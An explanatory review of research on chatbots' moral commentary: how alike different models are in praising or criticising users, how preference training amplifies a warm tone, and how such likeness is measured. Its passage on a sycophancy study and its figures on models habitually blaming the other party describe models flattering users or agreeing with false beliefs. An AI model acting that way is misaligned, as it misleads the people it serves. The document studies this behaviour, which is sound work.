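# How alike language models are in their moral commentary, and how training on human feedback shapes its tone

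## Moral commentary by chatbots and the training behind it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text to produce new text. People ask them for code and recipes, and also tell them about their quarrels, plans and past decisions. The replies often contain moral commentary, which here means any part of a reply that approves or disapproves of an action, openly or by implication. Researchers have tried to measure how often chatbots comment in this way and whether models from different companies approve of the same things. They have also asked how far training on human ratings accounts for the tone.

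A chatbot can judge a user's decision without using words like "right" or "wrong". If a user writes "I've decided to leave my partner," the chatbot could open with "That takes courage, and I'm glad you're putting yourself first," which implies that leaving is a good decision. It could ask whether the user has tried counselling and suggest waiting a few weeks, advice that implies the decision is doubtful. Or it could keep to practical matters, such as the lease and the joint bank account.

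In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) studies how chatbots respond when users say what they intend to do. He argues that friendly openings imply a moral stance, rather than mere politeness, because chatbots do not give them to every plan. In one of his examples, from August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "That's great!" to a user who was thinking of campaigning for Joe Biden, but called campaigning for Donald Trump "a significant decision". Each reply looks harmless alone, and readers can see the difference only by comparing them. Peterson cautions that single replies vary with wording and chance, so he bases his results on many prompts and on a praise score that compares the reply to a statement with the reply to its reverse.

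### Verdict, engagement, tone and reasons

Chatbots' moral commentary can be compared in several ways, including by verdict (whether they judge something acceptable, wrong or at fault) and by engagement rate (the share of replies that contain any praise or criticism). Peterson measured engagement by coding each reply +1 for praise or encouragement, 0 for neutral information and -1 for criticism, which included urging the user to reconsider, and then counting the replies with a code other than 0. Among models from 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo praised or criticised news outlets in 88% of its replies to statements about them, compared with 35% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. This gap is large, but it doesn't show whether the two models disagreed about any outlet, since their verdicts may have matched whenever both commented. Two models could also comment equally often and reach opposite verdicts.

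Moral tone is the manner of the commentary, such as warm, neutral, judgemental or preachy. Lambert (2026) illustrates differences in tone with a non-moral example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training methods described below. A user is panicking about a presentation. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, then suggests one practice run and a rest. The advice is nearly the same, but most readers would think the replies came from different advisers.

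Models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected judgements and written rationales from people and language models on 500 moral scenarios. Even where a model's label matched the majority of the human annotators, its rationale gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect, promise-keeping and desert. A survey of verdicts alone would miss such differences, which matter when the facts change. Suppose two models both approve of telling a friend that his weak novel is good, one because the lie spares his feelings and the other because he asked for support, not a review. If the friend is about to spend his savings on printing the novel, concern for his welfare now counts against the lie, while his request for support still favours it.

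### Likeness between models and variety within one

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same prompt with praise on one run and neutral information on the next. Within-model variety is how much one model's answers to a repeated prompt differ. Between-model agreement is how often different models give the same answer to the same prompt. The two are easy to confuse because variety limits agreement. If two models each praise the decision to leave a partner in half of their replies and stay neutral in the rest, a reply from one will match a reply from the other only 50% of the time, although the models behave identically. If both praise it in 95% of replies, their replies will match about 90% of the time.

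Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew the same distinction for open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time. They took 50 answers per prompt from each model and found heavy repetition within single models and close resemblance between models from different companies. Their evidence concerns the content and wording of mostly creative answers, so it bears on moral verdicts only indirectly. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same prompt resemble each other anyway because they share a topic and a format. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with answers to unrelated prompts. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the threshold for "similar". Some excess similarity remained after correcting for the effect of sharing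 a prompt. The same caution applies to moral commentary, because two replies to a user who plans to lie to her boyfriend will both mention honesty and trust, whoever built the models.

### From base model to chatbot

A developer starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict how a text continues, so it doesn't reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may carry on with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if completing a quiz. Given "I've decided to leave my partner", it might continue it as a diary entry or produce a forum thread of strangers quarrelling about it. The web contains both harsh and indulgent attitudes, and the surrounding text strongly influences which the model reproduces.

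In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model to answer prompts by imitating example answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became the standard, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, most of them generated by other models, including GPT-4o. If the example answers begin with sympathy, the fine-tuned model's answers will tend to as well.

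Next, the developer has the fine-tuned model produce two answers to each prompt, and a rater picks the better one. In early work at Anthropic, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a win or loss. The scale had no midpoint, so a rater who saw a warm answer and a plain one with identical advice still had to choose. The rater can also be a language model. Lambert estimates that a human choice costs a dollar or more and a model's choice less than a cent.

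The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a language model that predicts how well an answer would do with raters and gives it a single number, its reward. In preference training, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the choices come from humans and the algorithm uses reinforcement learning, which means learning from scored attempts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Lambert credits SFT with the question-and-answer format and preference training with the warm, engaging manner that users now expect.

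Current training is more complicated than this, because developers repeat the rounds, add reinforcement learning on mathematics and code with checkable answers, and sometimes deliberately train a personality. For Claude 3, Anthropic wrote down traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Without human feedback, the model then generated messages that a user might send, answered them, and ranked its own answers by how well they fitted the trait. A kind or careful tone in a recent chatbot may therefore come as much from a written list of traits as from human raters. Outsiders can seldom tell which, because the leading companies do not publish their full training methods.

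### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

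Preference training then looks for the model π that maximises

average reward of π's answers − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of π's answers have moved from those of π₀. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) likens this penalty to an adjustment cost in economics. The reward term makes whatever manner wins comparisons more frequent, whether raters prefer warmth or plain speaking. The penalty keeps the tone near that of the example answers and preserves some of their variety. β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, so the reward dominates when β is small.

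Now suppose that raters compare pairs of answers that are equally accurate and useful, and pick the warmer one 60% of the time. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula round gives the reward gap: r(warm) − r(plain) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. On these figures warmth barely counts, since four choices in ten go against it. But the objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β). For two kinds of answer this means

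odds of warm after training = odds before × exp(0.41/β) = odds before × 1.5^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent result and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. When β is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

| β | Warm share after training, from 50% | Warm share after training, from 10% |
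|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 86.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

If people choose the warmer response 60% of the time, training on their choices can produce a chatbot that is warm almost every time. Slocum and colleagues calculate that with an 80% preference and β at 0.1, the model gives the preferred response 99.9999% of the time.

These figures describe the end point of ideal training. Real runs stop earlier, and a real reward model scores warmth along with length, accuracy and formatting. The calculation also leaves out why raters split 60 to 40. Six people in ten might always like warmth while the rest never do, or everyone might lean slightly towards it. The reward gap is the same in both cases, but in the first, training nearly eliminates the tone that a large minority wanted.

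The effect of preference training also depends on the starting model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a study of agreement with users' false beliefs, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the share of answers with any yes-or-no feature changes in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share before training. If the starting model always or never shows the feature, this product is zero and the share does not change. In this idealised account, preference training magnifies tendencies that SFT left in place but cannot create new ones.

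Researchers explain the narrowing in different ways. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward. Without a penalty, the best policy is to give the top-scoring answer every time, however small its lead. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the usual form of the penalty, in which β both keeps the model near its starting point and keeps its answers varied. A developer who lowers β to give the reward more influence therefore also loses variety. Slocum and colleagues propose a separate weight for each effect, and one setting of these weights would bring the warm share in the example back to 60%. The two explanations are compatible, since maximising reward concentrates the answers and the penalty determines how much variety remains.

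Amplification within each company should make different companies' models more alike only if their raters lean the same way. Two developers' models might both start at 50% warm, with β at 0.1. If raters prefer warmth 60% of the time at one company and 55% at the other, the models end at 98% and 88% warm, and a reply from one matches the tone of a reply from the other about 87% of the time, up from 50%. If the second company's raters prefer warmth only 40% of the time, its model ends at 2%, and the two models' replies rarely match in tone.

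### Possible sources of likeness between developers

Peterson presumed that praise comes mainly from post-training (all training after the base model, including RLHF), but left the question open and noted that the original training text probably influences it too. Jiang and colleagues said it is unclear why models are alike. At least four explanations are worth testing, and each makes a different prediction.

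- Developers train base models on much the same web text. Likeness should then be detectable in base models, before anyone has trained them to answer. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, report signs of this for metaphors.
- The example answers used in SFT may resemble each other from company to company. In that case likeness should appear at the SFT stage, and replacing the examples should change it.
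- Raters may have similar tastes, or work from similar instructions. Lambert describes a market in which specialised data vendors supply raters to many developers. Reward models from different companies should then favour the same tone, and models should draw closer together during preference training.
- Developers train on the outputs of other companies' models, as Tülu 3 did with GPT-4o. Likeness should then be strongest between a model and the one that supplied its examples, and should extend to stock phrases that neither the web nor the raters would explain.

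These causes can act together. A sympathetic opening might be common in web advice columns, become more common in the example answers, and then become nearly constant because raters mildly like it. Comparing finished chatbots would show that they are alike, but not which step made them so. To find that out, researchers need access to the same model at successive stages of training, or an experiment that changes one part of the training and holds the others fixed.

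## Measuring moral tone and how much it varies

Most studies of moral commentary choose prompts, collect answers, label them, compute how much the labels agree or vary, and compare the result with a baseline. A choice at any of these steps can make models look more or less alike than they are.

### Prompts and repeated answers

Researchers have the most control when they write prompts specifically for the study. Peterson began with 116 short actions, such as "smile to my friend", that people in an earlier survey had rated from bad to good. He dropped eight, wrote reversed versions of the actions, and set them in sentences of varying formality and intensity to produce 2,016 prompts. The praise score depends on the reversals because, without them, a model that congratulates everybody would seem to approve of everything. Some of the prompts are odd, such as "I'm overwhelmed, so I'm just going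 to blame the government", which few users would type.

Researchers can control prompts even more tightly by using a template. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses one in which someone witnesses a crime, and only the crime, its severity, the culprit's closeness to the witness and the final question vary between prompts. The answers depended heavily on the final question, since the models nearly always said that reporting the crime was right but were much less likely to predict that people would report it. Researchers who confuse the two questions will mistake a model's prediction of human behaviour for its moral judgement.

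Forum posts are closer to what people really ask. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts from early 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. However, 55.6% of the models' verdicts on these posts blamed only the other party. Two models that habitually side with the narrator will often agree, regardless of how they interpret the details.

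*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for measuring the manner of models' replies. It uses 500 prompts that people typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote. The prompts are realistic, but general requests seldom invite moral comment.

The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Nearly any chatbot will praise a plan to help old people, so a list of such plans will produce high agreement. Jiang and colleagues' best-known example of repetition was a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested twelve topics chosen in advance, single models repeated themselves most on the time metaphor. The form of the request matters too. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, more than half of the verdicts changed when the models received only the post, with no request for a label.

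The number of answers drawn per prompt affects how much variation a study can detect. If a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all match with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, so the model will usually look perfectly consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran every post three times and also drew 15 answers for a random 200 posts. Even with 15 answers, a verdict that the model gives 3% of the time will be missing from 63% of samples. Schaeffer and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt.

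Researchers also set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Low settings make its answers more repetitive. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 0.4 and Schaeffer and colleagues used 1.0, so the variety in their results is not directly comparable. Peterson relied on varied wording, with 16 prompts for each news outlet. This keeps one phrase from deciding the result, but the spread of the answers then reflects both wording and chance.

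It is also hard to collect more answers later, because providers withdraw models. Two of the fifteen models in Schaeffer and colleagues' main experiment were no longer available for a follow-up check.

### Labels for single answers

Peterson used a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, as a "model judge" to code replies as praise, neutral or criticism. He reviewed the ambiguous cases himself, but these were generally less than 1% of replies.

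The scores then depend on the instructions to the judge. Chatbots often answer a harmful plan by recommending therapy, and a judge might score that as encouragement. For his experiment on everyday actions, Peterson therefore added a rule that suggesting counselling as a way to consider other options counts as criticism. The rule works when a user plans to hurt someone, but a sympathetic reply to "I've decided to leave my partner" could also count as criticism because it mentions a couples' counsellor. Using only three codes also leaves out most of the tone, since an effusive "Congratulations!" and a mild "that sounds reasonable" both score +1.

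Studies based on the Reddit forum usually borrow its five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information. If the prompt asks for one of these labels, the model's answer needs no interpretation. But people seeking advice get paragraphs. To classify free-form answers, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had GPT-4.1-mini assign the verdict, with the fifth label, "No Verdict", used for replies that only gave advice or summarised the problem.

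Researchers can also measure moral tone with word lists, which take fewer resources. Psychologists published the best known, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, in 2009. It sorts words under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and its second version separates virtue words from vice words. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) gives "compassion" and "harm" as examples for care, and "obey" and "disobey" for authority. An extended version, used in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), gives each word a probability under every heading.

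A program can count such words in thousands of replies within seconds, but each reply may contain only a few. The explanations in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* contained about five moral words each, so a single word made up about 20% of an explanation's moral profile. Purity words were so rare that the study left that category out.

Word lists also ignore context. "No harm done" contains a vice word, while "That's great to hear!" contains no moral word, although it may be the clearest approval in the reply. *MFTCXplain* (2025) notes that explicitly moral language is uncommon in everyday interactions, and that people's use of the dictionary's words doesn't match their moral concerns consistently across the five headings. According to *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), dictionary methods have very low accuracy and classifiers trained on labelled examples do better.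 *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) used a word list only to find candidate passages, and annotators then decided from the context whether each passage moralised.

Comparisons across languages add another source of error. The extended dictionary exists only in English, so *One Model, Many Morals* used a machine translation of it. Translating that version back into English and scoring its similarity to the original gave 0.81 for Hindi and only 0.68 for Arabic. A difference in moral wording between English and Arabic replies could therefore come partly from the translated dictionary.

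Word lists work better for features of tone that particular words usually express directly, such as confidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted markers of confidence, such as "clearly" and "obviously", and subtracted markers of doubt, such as "seems" and "perhaps". Retelling a dilemma in the third person raised this score by 0.082 per 100 words, the largest effect they found. This is about one extra marker in 1,200 words, so a reader of a one-paragraph verdict would be unlikely to notice it.

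### Agreement beyond chance

With labels in hand, the simplest statistic is the share of prompts on which two models get the same label. It can be high for a dull reason. Suppose two models each praise 90 of 100 actions, and their labels match on 86:

| | Model B praises | Model B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model A praises | 83 | 7 |
| Model A does not | 7 | 3 |

If each model handed out its 90 praises at random, both would praise an action with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and neither would with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the models fill:

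κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. In the example it is only 0.22 because each model declines to praise ten actions, and only three of those are the same. A user who switches from one model to the other will still get the same label 86% of the time, so for that user the models are much alike. Kappa is more useful for judging whether the models share a view of which actions deserve no praise.

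Kappa becomes hard to interpret when one label dominates. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check whether edits to 100 dilemmas had changed the intended feature. One answered yes every time and the other answered yes 98 times. They agreed on 98% of the dilemmas, but kappa was 0.00. Similarly, if a chatbot praises nearly everything, its kappa with any other model will tend to be low and a few cases will change it a lot, so a study should print the full table of counts next to kappa.

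Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

Expected disagreement is calculated from all the labels pooled together. For the two models above, observed disagreement is 0.14 and expected disagreement is about 0.181, so alpha is 0.23, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful in messier cases because it works with any number of labellers and with missing labels, and it can count some disagreements as worse than others. On Peterson's scale, praise is further from criticism than from neutrality. Basic kappa counts both disagreements equally, but alpha can use the squared distance between the codes, which makes praise against criticism count four times as much as praise against neutrality. Dominant labels are still a problem for alpha, which was −0.01 for the two reviewers.

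Some studies let a labeller tick several reasons for one verdict. Machidon compares such answers by Jaccard overlap, the number of reasons both labellers chose divided by the number at least one chose. If one labeller ticks harm and respect and another ticks harm and honesty, the overlap is one third.

### How well model judges match people

Researchers also use kappa to check the judges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people assign the five fault labels to a sample of free answers that included extra ambiguous ones. After removing duplicates, they had 59 answers to compare.

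| Who labelled | Kappa, five labels | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.588 | 67.8% |
| First person and model judge | 0.356 | 47.5% |
| Second person and model judge | 0.465 | 55.9% |

They summarise the judge's kappa with people as 0.35 to 0.45. When they merged the five labels into two, according to whether the reply faults the narrator, kappa rose to between 0.79 and 0.90. The two people had a kappa of 0.76 with each other on the merged labels. So the judge can tell whether a reply faults the narrator about as well as a person can, but it is poor at sorting replies into five kinds. With only 59 answers, the figures are rough, and the true value behind the 47.5% could easily be 35% or 60%. The extra ambiguous answers probably make the judge look worse than it would on a typical batch.

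The judge errs towards "No Verdict", choosing it for 40% of the answers, while people chose it for 15% to 19%. It seems to mistake hedged advice for a refusal to judge. Labelling more answers will not remove this bias. An engagement rate based on the judge's labels would be too low, especially for models that phrase their criticism as tactful suggestions. The bias also matters for the finding that more than half of the verdicts change when nobody asks for a label, because the judge assigned the verdicts on one side of that comparison. The result is safer when the verdicts are reduced to whether the narrator is at fault.

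Random errors also distort comparisons between models. Suppose there are two possible labels, two models' replies always deserve the same one, and a judge labels each reply correctly 80% of the time, independently. The judge's labels will match in only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Bias that affects both models' labels can instead make the models look more alike than they are. For example, a judge that calls every tactful reply neutral will miss the difference between a model that hints the user was wrong and one that hints the user was right. Differences of a few percentage points in a fine-grained category, such as "no one at fault", therefore deserve little weight unless the study shows that its judge can recognise that category.

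People are an imperfect standard too. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports that annotators often missed moral content that language models detected, and that an independent expert sided with the models in most of the disputed posts. But the expert saw only posts where the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, so the check could not show how often people rightly notice something that the models miss.

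### Pairwise labels and the strength measure

Judging which of two replies is warmer is often easier than scoring the warmth of either, so Findeis and colleagues use pairs of replies. A model judge compares two replies to one prompt and picks the one that shows a trait more, such as "is more polite" or "includes more ethical considerations". It can also answer "both" or "neither". A trait's relevance is the share of pairs for which the judge picks one reply.

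To find out whether a model shows a trait, they check how often the reply the judge picked is that model's. To find out whether human raters reward a trait, they check how often it is the reply the raters preferred. Then

strength = Cohen's kappa × relevance.

Kappa takes chance agreement to be 0.5 because the judge sees the two replies in random order. Suppose a study compares a model with a reference model on 1,000 prompts, and the judge finds a difference in ethical comment on 300 of them. It picks the tested model 240 times and the reference 60 times. Agreement is 240/300 = 0.8, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, relevance is 300/1,000 = 0.3 and strength is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Strength also equals wins minus losses, divided by all pairs, which is (240 − 60)/1,000 = 0.18.

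The usual estimate of chance agreement, based on how often each labeller picks each position, would make kappa unusable here. The files always list the tested model first, so always picking the tested model looks like a fixed preference for the first position, and kappa would be zero or undefined for every model and trait.

Weighting by relevance keeps rare traits from dominating a ranking of a whole dataset's traits. In one set of 10,000 comparisons, the judge found a difference in offensiveness in only 70. Human raters chose the more offensive reply in most of those, which gives a kappa of 0.74 and a strength of 0.005. But the weighting hides much of what matters for moral commentary. If one prompt in a hundred mentions a lie, a model could preach at every user who mentions one and still have a strength close to zero for ethical comment. Readers can detect such a habit only if the prompts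 raise moral issues or the study reports kappa and relevance separately.

Strength is also relative to the other replies. If every model compliments its users equally often, they all score zero for compliments, as they would if none ever did. The measure can show that models are similar without showing how warm any of them is.

Two members of the team checked the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on ten traits in 101 comparisons, without seeing its choices. When both sides thought a trait relevant, the judge picked the same reply as the people 88% of the time on average, the same rate at which the two people agreed with each other. The people were less consistent about whether a trait was relevant. They agreed in 82% of cases, but their average kappa was 0.34, and for politeness it was 0.09. The ten traits included politeness, confidence and an avoidant tone, but not compliments or ethical comment,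 the two closest to moral commentary.

Findeis and colleagues then relabelled their comparisons of ten models with a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The two judges ordered the models similarly on most traits, but individual scores could change sign. With GPT-4o as the reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.47 for politeness from the Gemini judge and −0.22 from the Claude judge. The judges' scores differed by at most 0.11 for compliments and 0.07 for ethical comment, though the second figure is weak reassurance because nearly all the ethical comment scores were close to zero. On average, each judge gave slightly higher scores to models from its own developer. The team could not tell whether the judges favoured those models or interpreted some traits differently. A difference in tone between two developers' models is more credible when judges from two other companies both find it.

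### Variety within a model's answers

For one model answering one prompt many times, researchers need a measure of spread. Entropy is the usual one. If the model gives answer k in a share pₖ of runs, then

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Entropy is zero when every answer is the same and grows as the answers spread out. Suppose a chatbot praises a plan in 70% of runs, stays neutral in 20% and criticises it in 10%. The entropy is then H = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Raising e to this power gives the effective number of answers, e^0.80 ≈ 2.2. The chatbot is about as varied as one choosing among 2.2 equally likely answers.

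Van Nuenen and Sachdeva divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of labels, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The result depends on how many labels the study offers. The chatbot in the example scores 0.73 with three labels, but would score 0.50 if the study had offered five and it still used only three. Their averages, with five labels, ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. A model that gives the same verdict 14 times out of 15 scores 0.15, so even DeepSeek's variation was equivalent to roughly one different verdict in 15 per post.

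Very different patterns of answers can have nearly the same effective number. A model that splits its responses evenly between two answers has an effective number of 2. A model that gives one answer 85% of the time and five others 3% of the time each has an effective number of 1.9, though its users usually get the same answer. The share of the most common answer, 50% for the first model and 85% for the second, shows the difference.

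Schaeffer and colleagues had a related problem with 750 metaphors for time. About 80% compared time to a river, yet the effective number of comparisons was 6.2 because 132 replies offered several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9. Similarly, a reply to someone seeking moral advice about a break-up that sets out what a friend, a therapist and a lawyer might say would add three stances to the count, even though it endorses none of them.

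Pooling the answers of several models hides whether the variety comes from differences between the models or from variation within each one. If one model always praises a plan and another always criticises it, the choice of model determines the verdict, and the pool has an effective number of 2. The effective number is also 2 if each model praises the plan half the time and criticises it half the time, even though the choice of model then makes no difference. A study therefore needs to measure the variety within each model as well as the variety of the pool.

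### Embedding similarity

Labels reduce an answer to a category. To compare whole texts, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The cosine similarity between two answers' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The method needs no categories and no judge, but readers can't interpret a similarity of, say, 0.75 without knowing what score to expect from answers that differ.

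Jiang and colleagues' figure of 0.75 is far above the median similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is about 0.11 with the embedding model they used. But it is unremarkable against Schaeffer and colleagues' fairer baseline, which uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. The median for those pairs was 0.72 when Schaeffer and colleagues told ideas apart by clustering the vectors, and 0.70 when a language model labelled the core idea of each text. Even so, Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the baseline pairs.

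Embeddings also respond to changes in wording even when the ideas stay the same. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one model's vectors spread over 66% more directions by one measure. The effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The risk is greater for moral commentary, because one word can reverse the verdict. "You were right to tell her the truth" and "You were wrong to tell her the truth" are likely to score as very similar. A suitable baseline would be pairs of replies to the same user that reach opposite verdicts. If those pairs already score 0.8, a score of 0.8 between two developers' chatbots is no evidence that they judge alike, though it could still be evidence that they sound alike.

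### Comparing models with themselves and with people

Disagreement between models needs a baseline as well, because even identical models disagree when their answers vary. Let pₖ and qₖ be the shares of answer k from models A and B. Two answers from A differ with probability 1 − Σ pₖ², and an answer from A differs from one of B's with probability 1 − Σ pₖqₖ. Subtracting the average self-disagreement of the two models from the disagreement between them leaves

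½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²,

which is zero only if the models give every answer equally often.

Suppose model A praises a plan in 70% of runs and is neutral in the rest, while model B praises it in half its runs and is neutral in the other half. A reply from A and a reply from B will differ in tone 50% of the time. But two replies from A will differ 42% of the time and two from B will differ 50% of the time, an average of 46%, so only 4 points of the disagreement come from a difference between the models.

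In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, chance can explain only a small part of the disagreement between models, at least at the low temperature they used. Pairs of models gave different verdicts on 23% to 37% of posts. A single model changed its verdict at least once in three runs on only 4% to 13% of posts. Any two of its runs differed less often, on roughly 3% to 9% of posts, because when one of the three runs differs, the other two still match. A single model's verdicts would probably vary more at a higher temperature.

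Agreement between people provides a baseline for judging how alike models are. On Machidon's 500 moral scenarios, three leading models matched each other in 91.2% of cases on average, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two labellers) of 0.815. Human annotators matched each other in 88.1%, with a kappa of 0.755, so the models were only slightly more alike than the people. However, the annotators came from a pool of five, and a more varied group might well have agreed less. The 91% is compatible with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 63% to 77% because Machidon used short, clear scenarios with mostly two possible verdicts, while they used long forum posts with five.

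A human baseline is harder to get for free text. Schaeffer and colleagues asked people online to answer three of the prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A study of moral tone could avoid this problem by taking human replies from advice columns and forum threads that predate chatbots.

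## Experiments on praise and criticism of everyday actions

In Peterson's experiment on everyday actions, the user mentions a plan without asking for a verdict, as in much ordinary use. He chose six models in June 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B. Their developers have all released newer models since, so his figures describe a past generation. He concluded that the models respond to everyday actions in much the same way. His figures show that the six comment about equally often, but not whether they approve of the same things. He also concluded that a chatbot has to praise and criticise users a great deal to match human moral judgement, but it could match people with much less comment than he suggests.

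### The actions and their human ratings

The list of actions comes from Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They asked 234 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, questions such as "Should I steal money?" and allowed only yes or no as answers. About three quarters of the participants lived in Brazil, India, Britain or the United States, and the rest lived in six other countries. An action's rating is the share of people who said yes. "Smile to my friend" got 0.98 and "misinform my friend" got 0.18.

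This kind of rating measures how many people approve, but not how strongly. If everyone thinks theft and murder are wrong, both should get zero, even if people think murder is much worse. In practice, the lowest rating in Peterson's set was 0.12, and about a fifth of the online participants said yes to harming people. Schramowski and colleagues also tested 29 students in person, and all said no. Some of the online participants were presumably clicking carelessly, even though the team had removed 48 who failed control questions or gave nearly the same answer throughout. Small differences between the ratings of clearly bad actions therefore mean little. Some ratings also depend on who is asked. About 90% of the online group approved of eating meat, compared with half of the students.

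Peterson used 108 of these actions, each with a reversed version. From the codes for the replies (+1, 0 or -1) he calculated, for each action,

praise score = average code for the action − average code for its reverse.

The praise score measures whether a model treats an action differently from its opposite. A model that praises a user for planning to be a good person and criticises one for planning to be a bad person gets 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum. A model that congratulates both gets 1 − 1 = 0, as does one that stays neutral both times.

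### Results for the six models

Peterson compared the praise scores with the human ratings using Spearman and Pearson correlations. Spearman measures how closely the model and the people agree on the order of the actions, and Pearson measures how closely the two sets of numbers fit a straight line. Both are 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

| Model | Engagement, everyday actions | Engagement, news sources | Engagement, world leaders | Spearman with human ratings | Pearson with human ratings |
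|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71% | 88% | 91% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69% | 73% | 71% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 61% | 72% | 56% | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 64% | 35% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64% | 75% | 72% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72% | 78% | 83% | 0.65 | 0.61 |

All six models clearly tend to favour the same actions as people. Peterson found hardly any outliers. The models' responses were perhaps more favourable than the raters' to "be a feminist" and less favourable to killing mosquitoes and borrowing books.

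The correlations are weaker evidence of fine moral judgement. A model that sorted the actions perfectly into a good half and a bad half, with no further distinctions, would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.87 with the human ratings, higher than any of the six models achieved. The results are therefore compatible with models that can mostly tell good from bad but cannot tell how good or bad an action is. When Peterson split the actions into twelve categories, the correlations within categories varied more and some models matched people less well, as one would expect if much of the overall match comes from separating kindness from cruelty.

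Averaged over the listed everyday actions and their reversed versions, the models' engagement rates differed by only 11 percentage points, from 61% to 72%. The range was similar for the listed actions, from 64% to 73%, but much wider for the reversed versions, from 54% for Qwen to 79% for Llama 3. So even for personal matters, a user's chance of getting a neutral answer could depend a good deal on the model.

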